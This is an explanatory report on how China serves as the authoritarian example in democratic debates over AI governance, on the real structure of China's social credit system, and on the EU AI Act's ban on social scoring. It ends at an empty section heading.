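# China as the Authoritarian Example in Democratic Debates over AI Governance

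## Five ways China is used as an argument about AI

People in democracies often cite China to support opposite policies on artificial intelligence (AI), pointing to how its government uses the technology and how quickly its companies have closed in on American ones. On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The draft set up a voluntary programme for government agencies to test powerful new models ninety days before release. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he did not want to put that lead at risk (PBS, 2026).

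Trump signed a slimmer order on 2 June, with thirty days instead of ninety. The next day Matt Sheehan (2026), a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, drew the opposite lesson, that a country could regulate AI and still compete. "Just look at China," he wrote in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. He pointed out that China had spent four years imposing heavier AI rules than any other country, and had largely caught up with the United States during that time.

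Both men were talking about AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards, official bodies and company promises that shape how people build and use AI. It covers both the companies that make AI and the police forces and ministries that use it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares how three governments talk about AI and security. It finds that the European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of state and society. Trump's order concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the spring of 2026 these included Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with cybersecurity abilities that worried officials.

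In these debates, China is the standard example of authoritarian rule, meaning government by leaders whom voters cannot remove and whom courts, journalists and rival parties cannot restrain. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, said bluntly in 2023 that China's leaders "view A.I. as a way to achieve population control" (Fortune, 2023). It matters which part of the definition a speaker relies on. A city councillor might worry about surveillance cameras, while a senator might worry about what an unaccountable government could do with military power.

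### The five arguments

Each argument has three premises: a factual claim about China, a claim that the comparison fits the case at hand, and a claim that the proposed policy would have the promised effect. Speakers usually state the first and leave the other two implicit.

The warning argument is "Do not become China". In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban the use of face recognition by its own departments. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who helped draft the law, told reporters that people had seen the technology "used in places like China to track and control populations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the point general in a January 2026 essay. Democracies should use AI for defence, The Decoder quotes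 him as writing, in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". A month later his company was in open dispute with the Pentagon, in part over mass surveillance of Americans, as Fortune (2026) reported. The full form is:

1. The Chinese state uses this technology to track and control its people.
2. The practice proposed here resembles the Chinese one in the respects that do the harm.
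3. A ban or a limit would prevent that harm here.

Opponents tend to attack the second premise, often with the contrast argument, "We are not China." Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-backed think tank, called it silly to compare American surveillance with China's when only the United States has strong constitutional protections. He added in KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) that San Francisco was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China", stuck with outdated technology.

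1. In China no independent court, free press or contested election stops the state from abusing this technology.
2. This country has such restraints, and they reach this technology.
3. Under those restraints, people here would get the benefits without the abuse.

The second half of the second premise is the weak point. A New Orleans law allowed only limited use of face recognition and forbade using it for surveillance, but according to the ACLU, police there secretly used live face recognition for two years. Even in a country with excellent courts, secret surveillance can escape review because the courts never hear about it.

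Trump's remark was a race argument: "Do not let China win."

1. China is close behind in AI and would use a lead to harm democracies.
2. The two countries want the same prize, so time lost here is ground gained there.
3. Rejecting the rule, or funding the programme, would protect the lead.

Of the five arguments, the need to beat China in the AI race is used to support the widest range of policies. In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp reported that members of Congress cited the race in early 2026 to support more coal power and to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited it to support tighter limits on chip sales to China. Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation use it too. A Senate Commerce Committee paper starts from the need to beat China and warns against adopting "the command-and-control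 policies of Europe". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also wants to beat China, but argued in June 2025 that America would lose without regulation (Axios, 2025). In a release from his office, he predicts that without protection from AI "our nation will rot from the inside out", which would let China pass it.

The supply argument is "Do not equip China". When Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's, he said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States", according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). Here the middle premise links a product to a use, where the other arguments compare one country with another:

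1. The Chinese state would use the technology for repression or military power.
2. The goods on sale matter for that use, and China could not easily buy or make substitutes.
3. Refusing to sell would deny China the capability, or at least delay it.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until 2026, disputes the part about substitutes. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he prefers Chinese AI running on American chips to a China with a reason to build its own. Politicians often combine the supply and race arguments, but the supply argument can stand alone. A company can refuse to sell police cameras for use in repression even if there is no AI race.

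The last is the likeness argument, that "Rules like these are what Beijing has". In June 2026 Sacks attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the federal government half of the leading AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that America could beat China and still "end up with a CCP-style social credit system" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The newsletter Interconnected has made a milder comparison between China and Washington's growing intervention in technology companies, while granting that America is still far from the Chinese case.

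1. In China the state controls AI companies, and through them what people may see and say.
2. The proposed rule would give the government here a comparable power.
3. Rejecting the rule would keep that power out of its hands.

The likeness argument is similar to the warning argument, but it is usually made against regulating AI companies, while the warning argument is made against what a government does to people with AI. Sacks's version combines the two, since he feared that a government that owned the companies would use them for surveillance.

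| Argument | Policies that speakers defend with it | Policies that speakers oppose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Bans on police face recognition; limits on AI surveillance of citizens | Face-matching cameras in public places |
| Contrast | Police face recognition under oversight | Outright bans |
| Race | Faster permits, coal power, military AI budgets, chip export limits; for Murphy, AI regulation | State AI laws, mandatory safety tests, pauses; for chip sellers, export limits |
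| Supply | Export controls; location checks built into chips | Sales of advanced chips to China |
| Likeness | Leaving AI to the market | Government stakes in AI companies; federal rules for frontier AI |

These arguments gathered over about a decade. The account in Transformer supplies most of the steps below.

- 2017: China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles took notice.
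- 2018: Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.
- 2019: San Francisco's supervisors passed their face recognition ban while its supporters and opponents argued over whether China was a fair comparison.
- 2021: A national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.
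- 2022: The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.
- 2023: Andreessen said that talks about AI in Washington became "a completely different conversation" once China came up.
- 2024: Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Sacks cited the model as proof that Trump was right.
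- 2026: In July Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described another strong Chinese release landing in the middle of a fight over frontier AI rules, with American chief executives pleading that they could not slow down for fear of China.

### Two checks

It is often hard to tell how much of an argument depends on China and how much only mentions it. Two checks help. In the removal check, a reader takes China out of the argument and looks at what is left. In the reversal check, the reader keeps the fact about China and tries to use it to argue for the opposite policy.

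Suppose a city is deciding whether to buy live facial recognition cameras, which match the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. Some councils have already made this choice. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that Preston and North Tyneside, in the north of England, each operate more than 100 facial recognition cameras.

Opponents of the purchase say it would make the city like China. They can also argue against it without mentioning China, by pointing to wrongful stops, the loss of anonymity at protests, and studies that found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. San Francisco shows that such arguments can be enough to pass a law. The city began its review after the 2014 arrest of Denise Green, whom police forced to her knees at gunpoint because an automated license plate reader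 had mistaken her car for a stolen one. The city paid $500,000 to settle. The resulting ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), does not contain the word "China". Its findings concern racial injustice and people's ability to live "free of continuous government monitoring". Cagle's comparison to China illustrated a danger that the supervisors had already established on other grounds.

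Removing China from the debate weakens only some of the arguments for the cameras. Castro's claim that face recognition helps police find suspects and missing children, reported in Lever's *San Francisco ban highlights facial recognition fears* (2019), does not depend on China, but his claim about constitutional protections does. Without the comparison, a supporter can no longer just show that the city would be safer than Chinese cities, and needs local evidence that the city's own restraints are good enough. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), for instance, the British government promised an independent watchdog to oversee police use. The cameras in Preston and North Tyneside belong to councils, so a councillor who relied on the watchdog would need to know whether its remit covered them.

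China's use of face recognition to watch its population on a vast scale can support opposite conclusions. An opponent concludes that the city should not buy the cameras, because the technology makes that kind of control possible. A supporter concludes that the city may buy them, because the abuse in China comes from the lack of courts and elections. By Zuckerberg's 2018 argument, China's scale would also be a reason to hurry. The fact therefore cannot settle the dispute, which is over whether the danger comes chiefly from the equipment or from the lack of restraint on whoever runs it. Evidence from New Orleans bears on that question more directly than evidence from Beijing, because the question is about cities and police forces. Reports that China has tracked its Uyghur Muslim minority with such systems are harder to use on both sides, since they give a manufacturer a reason not to sell there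 and are hard to turn into a reason to sell.

The reversal check also exposes arguments that rely on incompatible descriptions of China. Jon Decker's opinion piece *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opposes federal AI rules because Chinese competitors face no such constraints, then calls central control un-American because "we can never beat China by adopting their model". The race argument depends on Chinese firms being free of rules, but the likeness argument treats rules as the Chinese model. Decker could reply that Beijing controls models' output but not their engineering. That reply is hard to defend on Sheehan's account, in which Chinese regulators vet training data and test models before public release, and some companies at first waited months for approval.

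Neither check shows whether a policy is right. When a premise is false, the conclusion loses one reason but keeps any others. Many people believe that China gives every citizen a single score, which *What about Whataboutism?* treats as a distortion of fragmented local trials. A legislator who voted to ban scoring citizens because of that belief was mistaken about China but may still have voted for a good law, since such a score would be unfair to the people who received it even if no government had built one.

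True premises can mislead as easily as false ones. Sheehan's facts are sound and his conclusions are careful. He writes that regulation did not cause China's catch-up, that access to capital, researchers and computing power mattered far more than policy, and that Washington should not simply copy Beijing. His evidence refutes the claim that regulating AI must mean falling behind, but it does not show how much ninety days of testing would have cost an American company, which is the figure Trump's decision depended on.

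## What China's social credit system is

When David Sacks warned that Americans could end up with a "CCP-style social credit system", he was probably relying on a picture his audience already had of an AI system that watches what every Chinese citizen buys, says and does, and reduces it all to one number. In this picture, the number decides who may travel, borrow money or keep a job. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found claims like this in European parliamentary debates and online commentary. In *China's social credit score*, he quotes one such claim, that anyone whose score drops to 950 faces re-education.

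China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, compliance records, lending data and small local schemes, not a single score. Different bodies run these for different purposes under one name. Brussee describes the system as "highly fragmented" and hardly digital, and most of it concerns businesses. The name causes confusion because the Chinese word *xinyong* can mean a person's trustworthiness as well as their credit with a bank.

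### The parts of the system

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the system's founding document, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, in 2014, seven months after a Communist Party plenum had called for a system to "commend honesty and punish dishonesty", according to China Leadership Monitor. Fraud, fake food and fatal accidents at work had angered the public. *Social Credit System in China* (Kuo, 2024), a legal study, lists the conduct the planners had in mind, including unsafe medicines, counterfeiting, tax evasion, benefit fraud and academic cheating. The planners wanted honesty in government, business, society and the courts, and they encouraged local governments to experiment, but their plan contains no score for citizens.

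The part of the system that affects individuals most is a list of people who evade court judgments. Chinese courts have long struggled to make losing parties pay. Unsatisfied judgments rose from 3.4 million cases in 2013 to 4.8 million in 2015, according to a judge quoted in the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016). The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, opened the list in October 2013. A few months later, when the court agreed on a travel ban with the national railway company and six central departments, the list had 55,920 names, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs*. By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets, according to Xinhua's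 *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019).

Regulators keep their own blacklists for serious offences such as fraud or heavy pollution. Under "joint punishment" agreements, a listing by one agency leads others to act too, in line with the official slogan that whoever is dishonest in one place will face restrictions everywhere. For example, a company on the food regulator's blacklist may have trouble when it applies to run a securities business, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum writes in Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019). Under a 2025 central guideline, seriously dishonest businesses also risk losing access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, Interesse writes in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. Daum points out that bans on buying plane tickets are essentially unique to the court list.

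Corporate compliance records cover far more businesses than the blacklists do. Every company has an 18-digit code for registration, tax and licensing, which officials use to combine its records from different agencies. The code itself carries no rating, but some agencies do grade companies. People's Daily (2026) reported that in 2026 the tax authority graded 54.7 million businesses on a five-step scale, and that 18.2 million of them corrected past errors to repair their standing. Companies with good grades get lighter inspection, while those with bad grades get closer attention. The grades don't measure a company's general conduct. Brussee found that Alibaba, the e-commerce group, held the highest possible score in its home province of Zhejiang despite its monopolistic behaviour.

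Credit data for lending resemble what banks use in many countries. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, records the loans and repayments of anyone who has borrowed. Its standard report contains no score, but its credit centre sells scores separately. Under a recent one-off measure, the bank automatically removes from the report any overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026. For small firms, the government runs a platform that gives banks access to company records. Banks had lent 37.3 trillion yuan through it by February 2025, according to the State Council.

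Local points schemes come closest to the popular picture of social credit. A few dozen towns and cities gave residents points for good conduct and planned to deduct them for bad conduct. Rongcheng, on the east coast, planned to penalize littering and jaywalking, and Suzhou planned to penalize cheating in online games and missing reservations. Suining reportedly took points from people who petitioned the government or posted certain comments online. Many other plans were never carried out. Daum wrote in 2019 that even the best-known schemes affected jobs and schooling so little that most residents had never heard of them.

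### One debtor, from judgment to removal

Suppose a furniture dealer owes a supplier 200,000 yuan, loses in court and does not pay.

1. The supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court looks for the dealer's assets. More than ten agencies help it search, including the police, the central bank and the aviation authority, as officials told Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*.
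2. The court decides whether the dealer is unwilling or unable to pay. Since 2024 the top court has told judges to keep these groups apart, GMT8 Press reports. Judges leave a debtor with no assets off the list. They can give one who is willing to pay, and may be able to, a grace period.
3. If the dealer has money and refuses to pay, the court lists him. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, sets out six grounds for listing, among them hiding behind sham lawsuits and resisting enforcement with forged evidence or violence.
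4. The court publishes his name and part of his identity card number. Local media may publish them as well, under a 2017 directive on public shaming that Fortune (2017) described.
5. The entry goes to government departments, banks and companies. The dealer can no longer buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, because the sellers check his identity number, and he may not buy luxury goods or serve as a company executive.
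6. If he pays, the court takes his name off the list. The other bodies must then update their own records, and some have been slow. One man learned that his bank still had him down as blacklisted when it refused him a credit card, according to Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*.

At the fifth step, some debtors evade the restrictions instead. A man surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, bought plane and train tickets despite the ban and went abroad 25 times, which shows that the system does not catch every violation. He also linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him, one of 4,461 people Chinese courts held criminally liable for defying judgments in 2025.

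The list shrank for the first time in 2024 and by another 5.2% in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). A court official called this a sign that enforcement was working, but leaving penniless debtors off the list would also shrink it, even if nobody paid more. The same report gives better evidence, a rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of civil judgments that losing parties carried out unprompted.

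### How Beijing curbed the scores and kept the rest

In late 2016 the central government's State Council wrote of exploring a "personal integrity score management system". Official Chinese media then criticised the local pilots for unlawfully restricting people's legal rights or tracking behaviour unrelated to credit. In 2019 the central authorities made clear that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Wenzhou switched to a rewards-only scheme that year. Rongcheng did the same in 2021 and also made membership voluntary. In December 2021 Beijing narrowed the kinds of behaviour that could enter the system. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes, and few people use them.

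The system kept growing for businesses. On 31 March 2025, the party and the cabinet issued a guideline with 23 measures to extend social credit to "all types of entities" under unified rules, the State Council announced. According to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025), the guideline still did not create a universal score and focused on business dealings and rating agencies.

Credit repair rules of 20 November 2025, in force since 1 April 2026, limit how long a bad record stays public: up to three months for minor matters, up to a year for general ones, and one to three years for serious ones. A company that has corrected the problem can apply for earlier removal after a minimum period and should get a reply within ten working days, or twenty in complex cases, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

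The other is a State Council plan of 29 March 2026 for grading companies from A to D, which Backer (2026) reproduces in translation in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. The plan forbids officials from using the grades to shut out competitors from other regions or to cut public services that a company is legally entitled to. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to clean up ratings that local governments created on their own. The plan also encourages online platforms to punish untrustworthy sellers jointly, which would extend a penalty on one marketplace to others.

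China had not passed a national social credit law by 17 January 2026, according to *Social Credit System Development Law* by NPC Observer, a site that follows the national legislature. Several authorities published a draft in November 2022, and Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) called it a trial balloon. In September 2023 the legislature put the law in the second of three priority groups, for submission "when the conditions become ripe" (NPC Observer's translation). Meanwhile, by Kuo's count, 20 provincial governments had made their own social credit laws. Most of these define social credit as a person's or organisation's record of meeting legal and contractual obligations.

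### Where the single score came from

The idea of a single score came from people conflating several real things. In 2015 the central bank allowed eight companies to prepare for licences as credit reporting agencies. One of them ran Sesame Credit, a programme from Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Financial. It gave customers who signed up a score based on their shopping as well as their finances, and high scores earned perks. Foreign accounts often presented it as the forerunner of a government score, but the central bank licensed none of the eight companies. In 2018 it instead licensed a single new agency, Baihang Credit, in which all eight held shares.

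Translation made the confusion worse. The Chinese term for credit reporting, *xinyong zhengxin*, was often translated as "credit scoring", which made a record of loans and repayments sound like a rating.

The press then combined these pieces into one story. In October 2017 Wired UK ran an article titled "Big Data Meets Big Brother as China Moves to Rate Its Citizens". Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) repeated the story, describing a plan to rate citizens' trustworthiness from 2020. That was the last year of the 2014 plan, whose lofty language about a society "where keeping trust is glorious" made the story easy to believe.

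On 4 October 2018 the American vice president, Mike Pence, called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Jamie Horsley of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, replied that the system he described did not exist. Pence was wrong, but he spoke a year before Beijing reined in the city pilots, when nobody outside the government could be sure how they would develop. This image of the system persisted after the pilots. When China later joined a United Nations pledge against using AI for social scoring, the move baffled people who thought China was the country that practised it.

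### What remains troubling

The corrections do not make the system harmless, and the scholars who debunk the score do not suggest that they do. Daum worries mainly that China lacks independent courts and a free press that could check officials who abuse their lists. Under the 2026 plan, for example, a company that disputes its grade must complain to the department that awarded it. Horsley found that the standards for blacklisting were not always clear, and that agencies did not always notify people or let them contest a listing. These findings support the first premise of the contrast argument, that little in China stops the state from abusing its tools, better than any story about scores does.

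Punishments have also reached relatives. Horsley reports that a student lost a university place because the student's father had not repaid a bank loan. That was an error, but such errors become likely when many institutions act on one another's lists. Other effects on families are deliberate. For example, listed debtors are barred from sending their children to expensive private schools.

Whether the system punishes critics depends on what counts as part of it. Suining punished them openly by deducting points for petitioning. The court list does so indirectly, because it enforces whatever the courts decide. A journalist who loses a defamation suit and refuses to apologise can end up on it by the same route as the furniture dealer. Daum asks whether the problem in such cases is the enforcement or the unjust laws behind it. For the most part, though, the state does not need social credit to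 act against dissidents. Brussee points out that it has many covert tools for that, which are far more efficient than scoring a whole population.

Horsley thought in 2018 that a political score could not be ruled out. China already outlaws reporting on protests and, in the Xinjiang region, "abnormal beards", and officials could make such offences grounds for blacklisting. Brussee considers a national score unlikely, since the authorities tried something like it and did not want it. The record since 2019 supports his view as far as individuals are concerned. It is less reassuring about how far the system could extend, because the draft law did not clearly define "social credit", which makes the term easy to stretch.

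Exaggerating China's system also does harm in democracies. Daum argues that a caricature of China makes anything milder look acceptable by comparison. If a city council shows that its cameras are not part of a citizen score, it has shown very little, because China's cameras are not part of one either.

| Common claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every Chinese citizen has a government score | False | Horsley found no national score in 2018, and Table.Media found none in the 2025 guideline |
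| AI computes social credit from cameras and internet use | False | The system mostly pools records that agencies already hold, such as penalties, permits and judgments (Verfassungsblog) |
| Sesame Credit was the government's scoring system | False | It was a private programme, and the central bank refused it a licence (Brussee) |
| Blacklisted people cannot buy plane tickets | Partly accurate | True of the court list, with 27.3 million purchases blocked by July 2019 (Xinhua); other blacklists rarely do this, and some debtors get round the ban |
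| Cities take points from people for jaywalking | Partly accurate | Rongcheng planned such penalties, but has allowed only rewards since 2021 (Brussee) |
| Relatives suffer for a debtor's conduct | Partly accurate | Limits on private schooling are deliberate; the student's lost university place was an error (Horsley) |
| The system punishes political critics | Partly accurate | Suining reportedly took points for petitions; the state relies mainly on other tools (Brussee) |
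| Social credit deals mainly with businesses and debtors | Accurate | The tax authority alone graded 54.7 million businesses in 2026 (People's Daily) |
| China has abandoned social credit | False | The State Council ordered a national system of company grades in March 2026 (Backer) |

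## The European ban on social scoring

The mistaken belief that China gives every citizen a single score helped to produce a European law. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed AI rules that would ban a few practices outright, including social scoring. The ban became Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and took effect on 2 February 2025. It is the clearest case of the warning argument, "Do not become China", becoming law, although the Act never mentions China.

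### How far China prompted the ban

The best evidence that the ban was a response to China is the wording of the 2021 draft, which covered only scoring of people's "trustworthiness" by "public authorities" or on their behalf. European politicians and journalists described China's system in much the same way, saying that the state graded its citizens' moral character. "Trustworthiness" is also one meaning of *xinyong*, the word in the system's Chinese name. Soon after the draft was proposed, Brussee wrote in *China's digital paradox* that the Commission "appeared inspired" by Western depictions of an AI-driven dystopia.

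Others in Brussels referred to China openly. A European Parliament study of biometric recognition cited China's "social credit score system" when it discussed mass surveillance. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civic groups, cited Chinese practice as a reason to strengthen the ban. Both came after the Commission's draft, so they are evidence of how people near the legislature understood the ban, but only weak evidence of what the drafters intended.

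The wording is not conclusive either. A drafter with no interest in China might also have started with public authorities, because people depend on them and have no alternative. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the EU's data protection authorities warned that social scoring "can lead to discrimination" and conflicts with the EU's fundamental values, an objection that does not depend on China's example. China probably supplied the example and some of the first wording, but only the drafters' own papers or testimony could prove it.

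### From the draft to the adopted text

The two versions share a structure and differ mainly in whom they cover.

| Element | 2021 draft | Adopted text | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | "Public authorities", or anyone acting "on their behalf" | Anyone | Banks, insurers and online platforms now fall under the ban |
| Acts covered | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, or using it | The same | None |
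| What the system does | Evaluates or classifies the "trustworthiness" of people over time | Evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over time | The score no longer has to concern character |
| What the score rests on | Social behaviour, or "known or predicted" personal characteristics | Social behaviour, or "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics | Guesses that a system draws from other data clearly count |
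| Unrelated treatment | Bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the source of the data | The same | None |
| Excessive treatment | Bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour | The same | None |

By June 2023 both the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament had extended the ban to private actors, according to Kuo. The usual explanation is that lawmakers saw that companies can score people as harmfully as governments can, and that "trustworthiness" was too narrow and vague to describe what the scores were for. A more awkward explanation is that lawmakers realised the Chinese system they feared did not exist, and redirected the ban towards European disputes, such as those over welfare-fraud scoring and commercial credit scores.

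The first explanation is better supported. Welfare-fraud scoring cannot explain why the ban was extended to companies, because public authorities do that scoring and the draft already covered them. Commercial credit scoring could explain it, but the EU's highest court did not rule on the practice until December 2023, after both institutions had changed the text. The popular image of China also persisted. In 2025 the Commission still illustrated the ban with an imaginary government that rates citizens on their social interactions, online activities, purchases and punctuality in paying bills, and makes it harder for those with low scores to travel, borrow or find work.

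Dropping "trustworthiness" broadened the ban from judgments of people's character, a fairly clear target, to judgments of "social behaviour", which covers almost anything a person does among other people. Credit agencies had reason to worry even under the narrower draft. *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation*, a response to the 2021 text, raised the question of whether some organisations, such as those in the credit business, would be exempt. The adopted Act answers this in a recital, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, which states that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose.

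### The legal test

Two days after the ban took effect, the Commission published its reading of it, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means. They break the ban into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
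2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their personal characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment of those people, either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

Much of the ban is broad. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Worse treatment counts even if it causes no damage, as when someone is singled out for an extra fraud inspection. The ban can apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. It can also apply when a human official takes part in the decision, as long as the AI's output plays a "sufficiently important role" in it. The Commission sets no threshold for that role. The Future of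 Privacy Forum suggests that the Dutch data protection authority's guidance on "meaningful human intervention" may help.

The ban normally does not cover one-off ratings from a single setting. Nor does it normally cover the scoring of companies, unless a company's score adds up the conduct of individuals and directly affects them. The exclusion of company scores would exempt most of what China's social credit system does, including the tax authority's grades for businesses.

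The European Commission's insurance examples show the difference between related and unrelated data. An insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car recorded speeding, if the increase is proportionate. But a life insurer may not use an AI system to set premiums based on a customer's bank spending if that spending is irrelevant to eligibility. If inspected, companies and agencies must show that their data are relevant and their treatment of people is proportionate. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

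### Four systems under the test

The Act does not govern Chinese courts or cities, but a European government could copy their schemes, and the test shows what would happen if it did.

The Chinese courts' list of people who evade judgments would probably fail the ban's first condition, that the system be AI. The Act treats a system as AI only if it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A judge decides who goes on the list, and a ticket seller's computer then checks whether an identity number is on it, which requires no inference. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* calls social credit the least digitised of the country's monitoring systems.

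If a court used AI to pick out likely evaders, the other two conditions would matter. Paying debts counts as social behaviour, and a label such as "untrustworthy" counts as a score. It would be harder to decide whether a ban on high-speed trains is unrelated to an unpaid judgment. A government could argue that someone who claims to have no money should not be buying expensive tickets. It would have more trouble justifying a ban that also stopped the debtor from travelling to work. The best-known punishment in China's social credit system might therefore be allowed under a European ban that people associate with China.

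A voluntary municipal points scheme, such as Rongcheng's since 2021, also falls outside the ban if staff add up the points by hand. If a European city used AI to award the points, and gave residents who volunteered cheaper bus fares and free library deposits, the scheme could be banned. The article has no exception for people who agree to be scored. The European Commission also notes that rewards, such as priority for housing, can count as bad treatment of those who miss out.

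The Commission accepts an online shop that gives loyal customers faster refunds, because everyone else still gets the standard service. By that reasoning, a small discount on bus fares would probably be allowed. Priority for scarce help, such as home nursing for the elderly, might not be, since giving a place to a high scorer means someone else loses it. The Commission's municipal example is far harsher than Rongcheng's current scheme. An AI system marks residents down for late library books or too little volunteering, and the city then withdraws their benefits and places them under closer surveillance.

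Ride-hailing companies let passengers rate drivers. The European Commission treats an average of these ratings as a collection of human opinions that need not involve AI. The ban may apply, however, if the company feeds the ratings into an AI system with other data and uses the result to assign rides. Giving drivers with low scores the worst jobs is unfavourable treatment, but it takes place in the context the data came from, so a driver would have to argue that it was unjustified or disproportionate. A driver permanently removed after a few bad ratings would have a better case than one given fewer airport trips. If the company used a driver's private spending or social media posts, the driver could also argue that the data came from an unrelated context.

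The welfare-fraud model fits the ban best. The European Commission describes a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud in childcare benefits, with low income and dual nationality among its criteria. The authority sorts suspected families into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", stops the benefit in many cases, demands repayment and refuses them the usual repayment plans. Many families fall deep into debt. The Commission cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority treated families similarly. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

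If an AI system did the sorting, a model of this kind would meet all three conditions. It would meet the third in both ways, because dual nationality has no evident bearing on whether a claim is honest and the penalties are out of proportion. An agency that applied the same profile by hand would not breach the AI Act, though it could breach discrimination and data protection law. The ban also allows an authority to use AI to estimate the risk of fraud from lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. The Dutch case is therefore more about the choice of data and the severity of the consequences than about the use of a score.

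### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

Credit scoring makes the line between banned and permitted practices harder to draw, because it is common, lawful and openly predictive. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's program uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay. The court applied the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and did not rule on the AI Act. It held that this scoring was "profiling", meaning automated evaluation of a person, and that a score can itself be an automated decision even when another company, such as a lender, takes the final step.

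The European Commission adopted both points in interpreting the social scoring ban. A SCHUFA-type score may count as an evaluation of personal characteristics, and the ban can apply to an agency even if someone else refuses the loan. But the Commission places credit scoring outside the ban if it draws on income, expenses and other financial circumstances and follows consumer protection law. EU consumer credit law forbids lenders from taking information from social networks for this purpose. An agency that used unrelated personal characteristics to decide who could have a housing loan would violate the ban.

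Credit scores that the ban doesn't cover are still regulated. Kuo notes that the Act classes AI for judging people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", which means it can be used under strict requirements. China's Sesame Credit, which looked at shopping as well as finances, would be harder to judge under the ban than SCHUFA. Its perks for good customers resemble the online shop's faster refunds, but loans that depended on what somebody bought would raise the question of whether the purchases were relevant.

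### Why China could accept UNESCO's version

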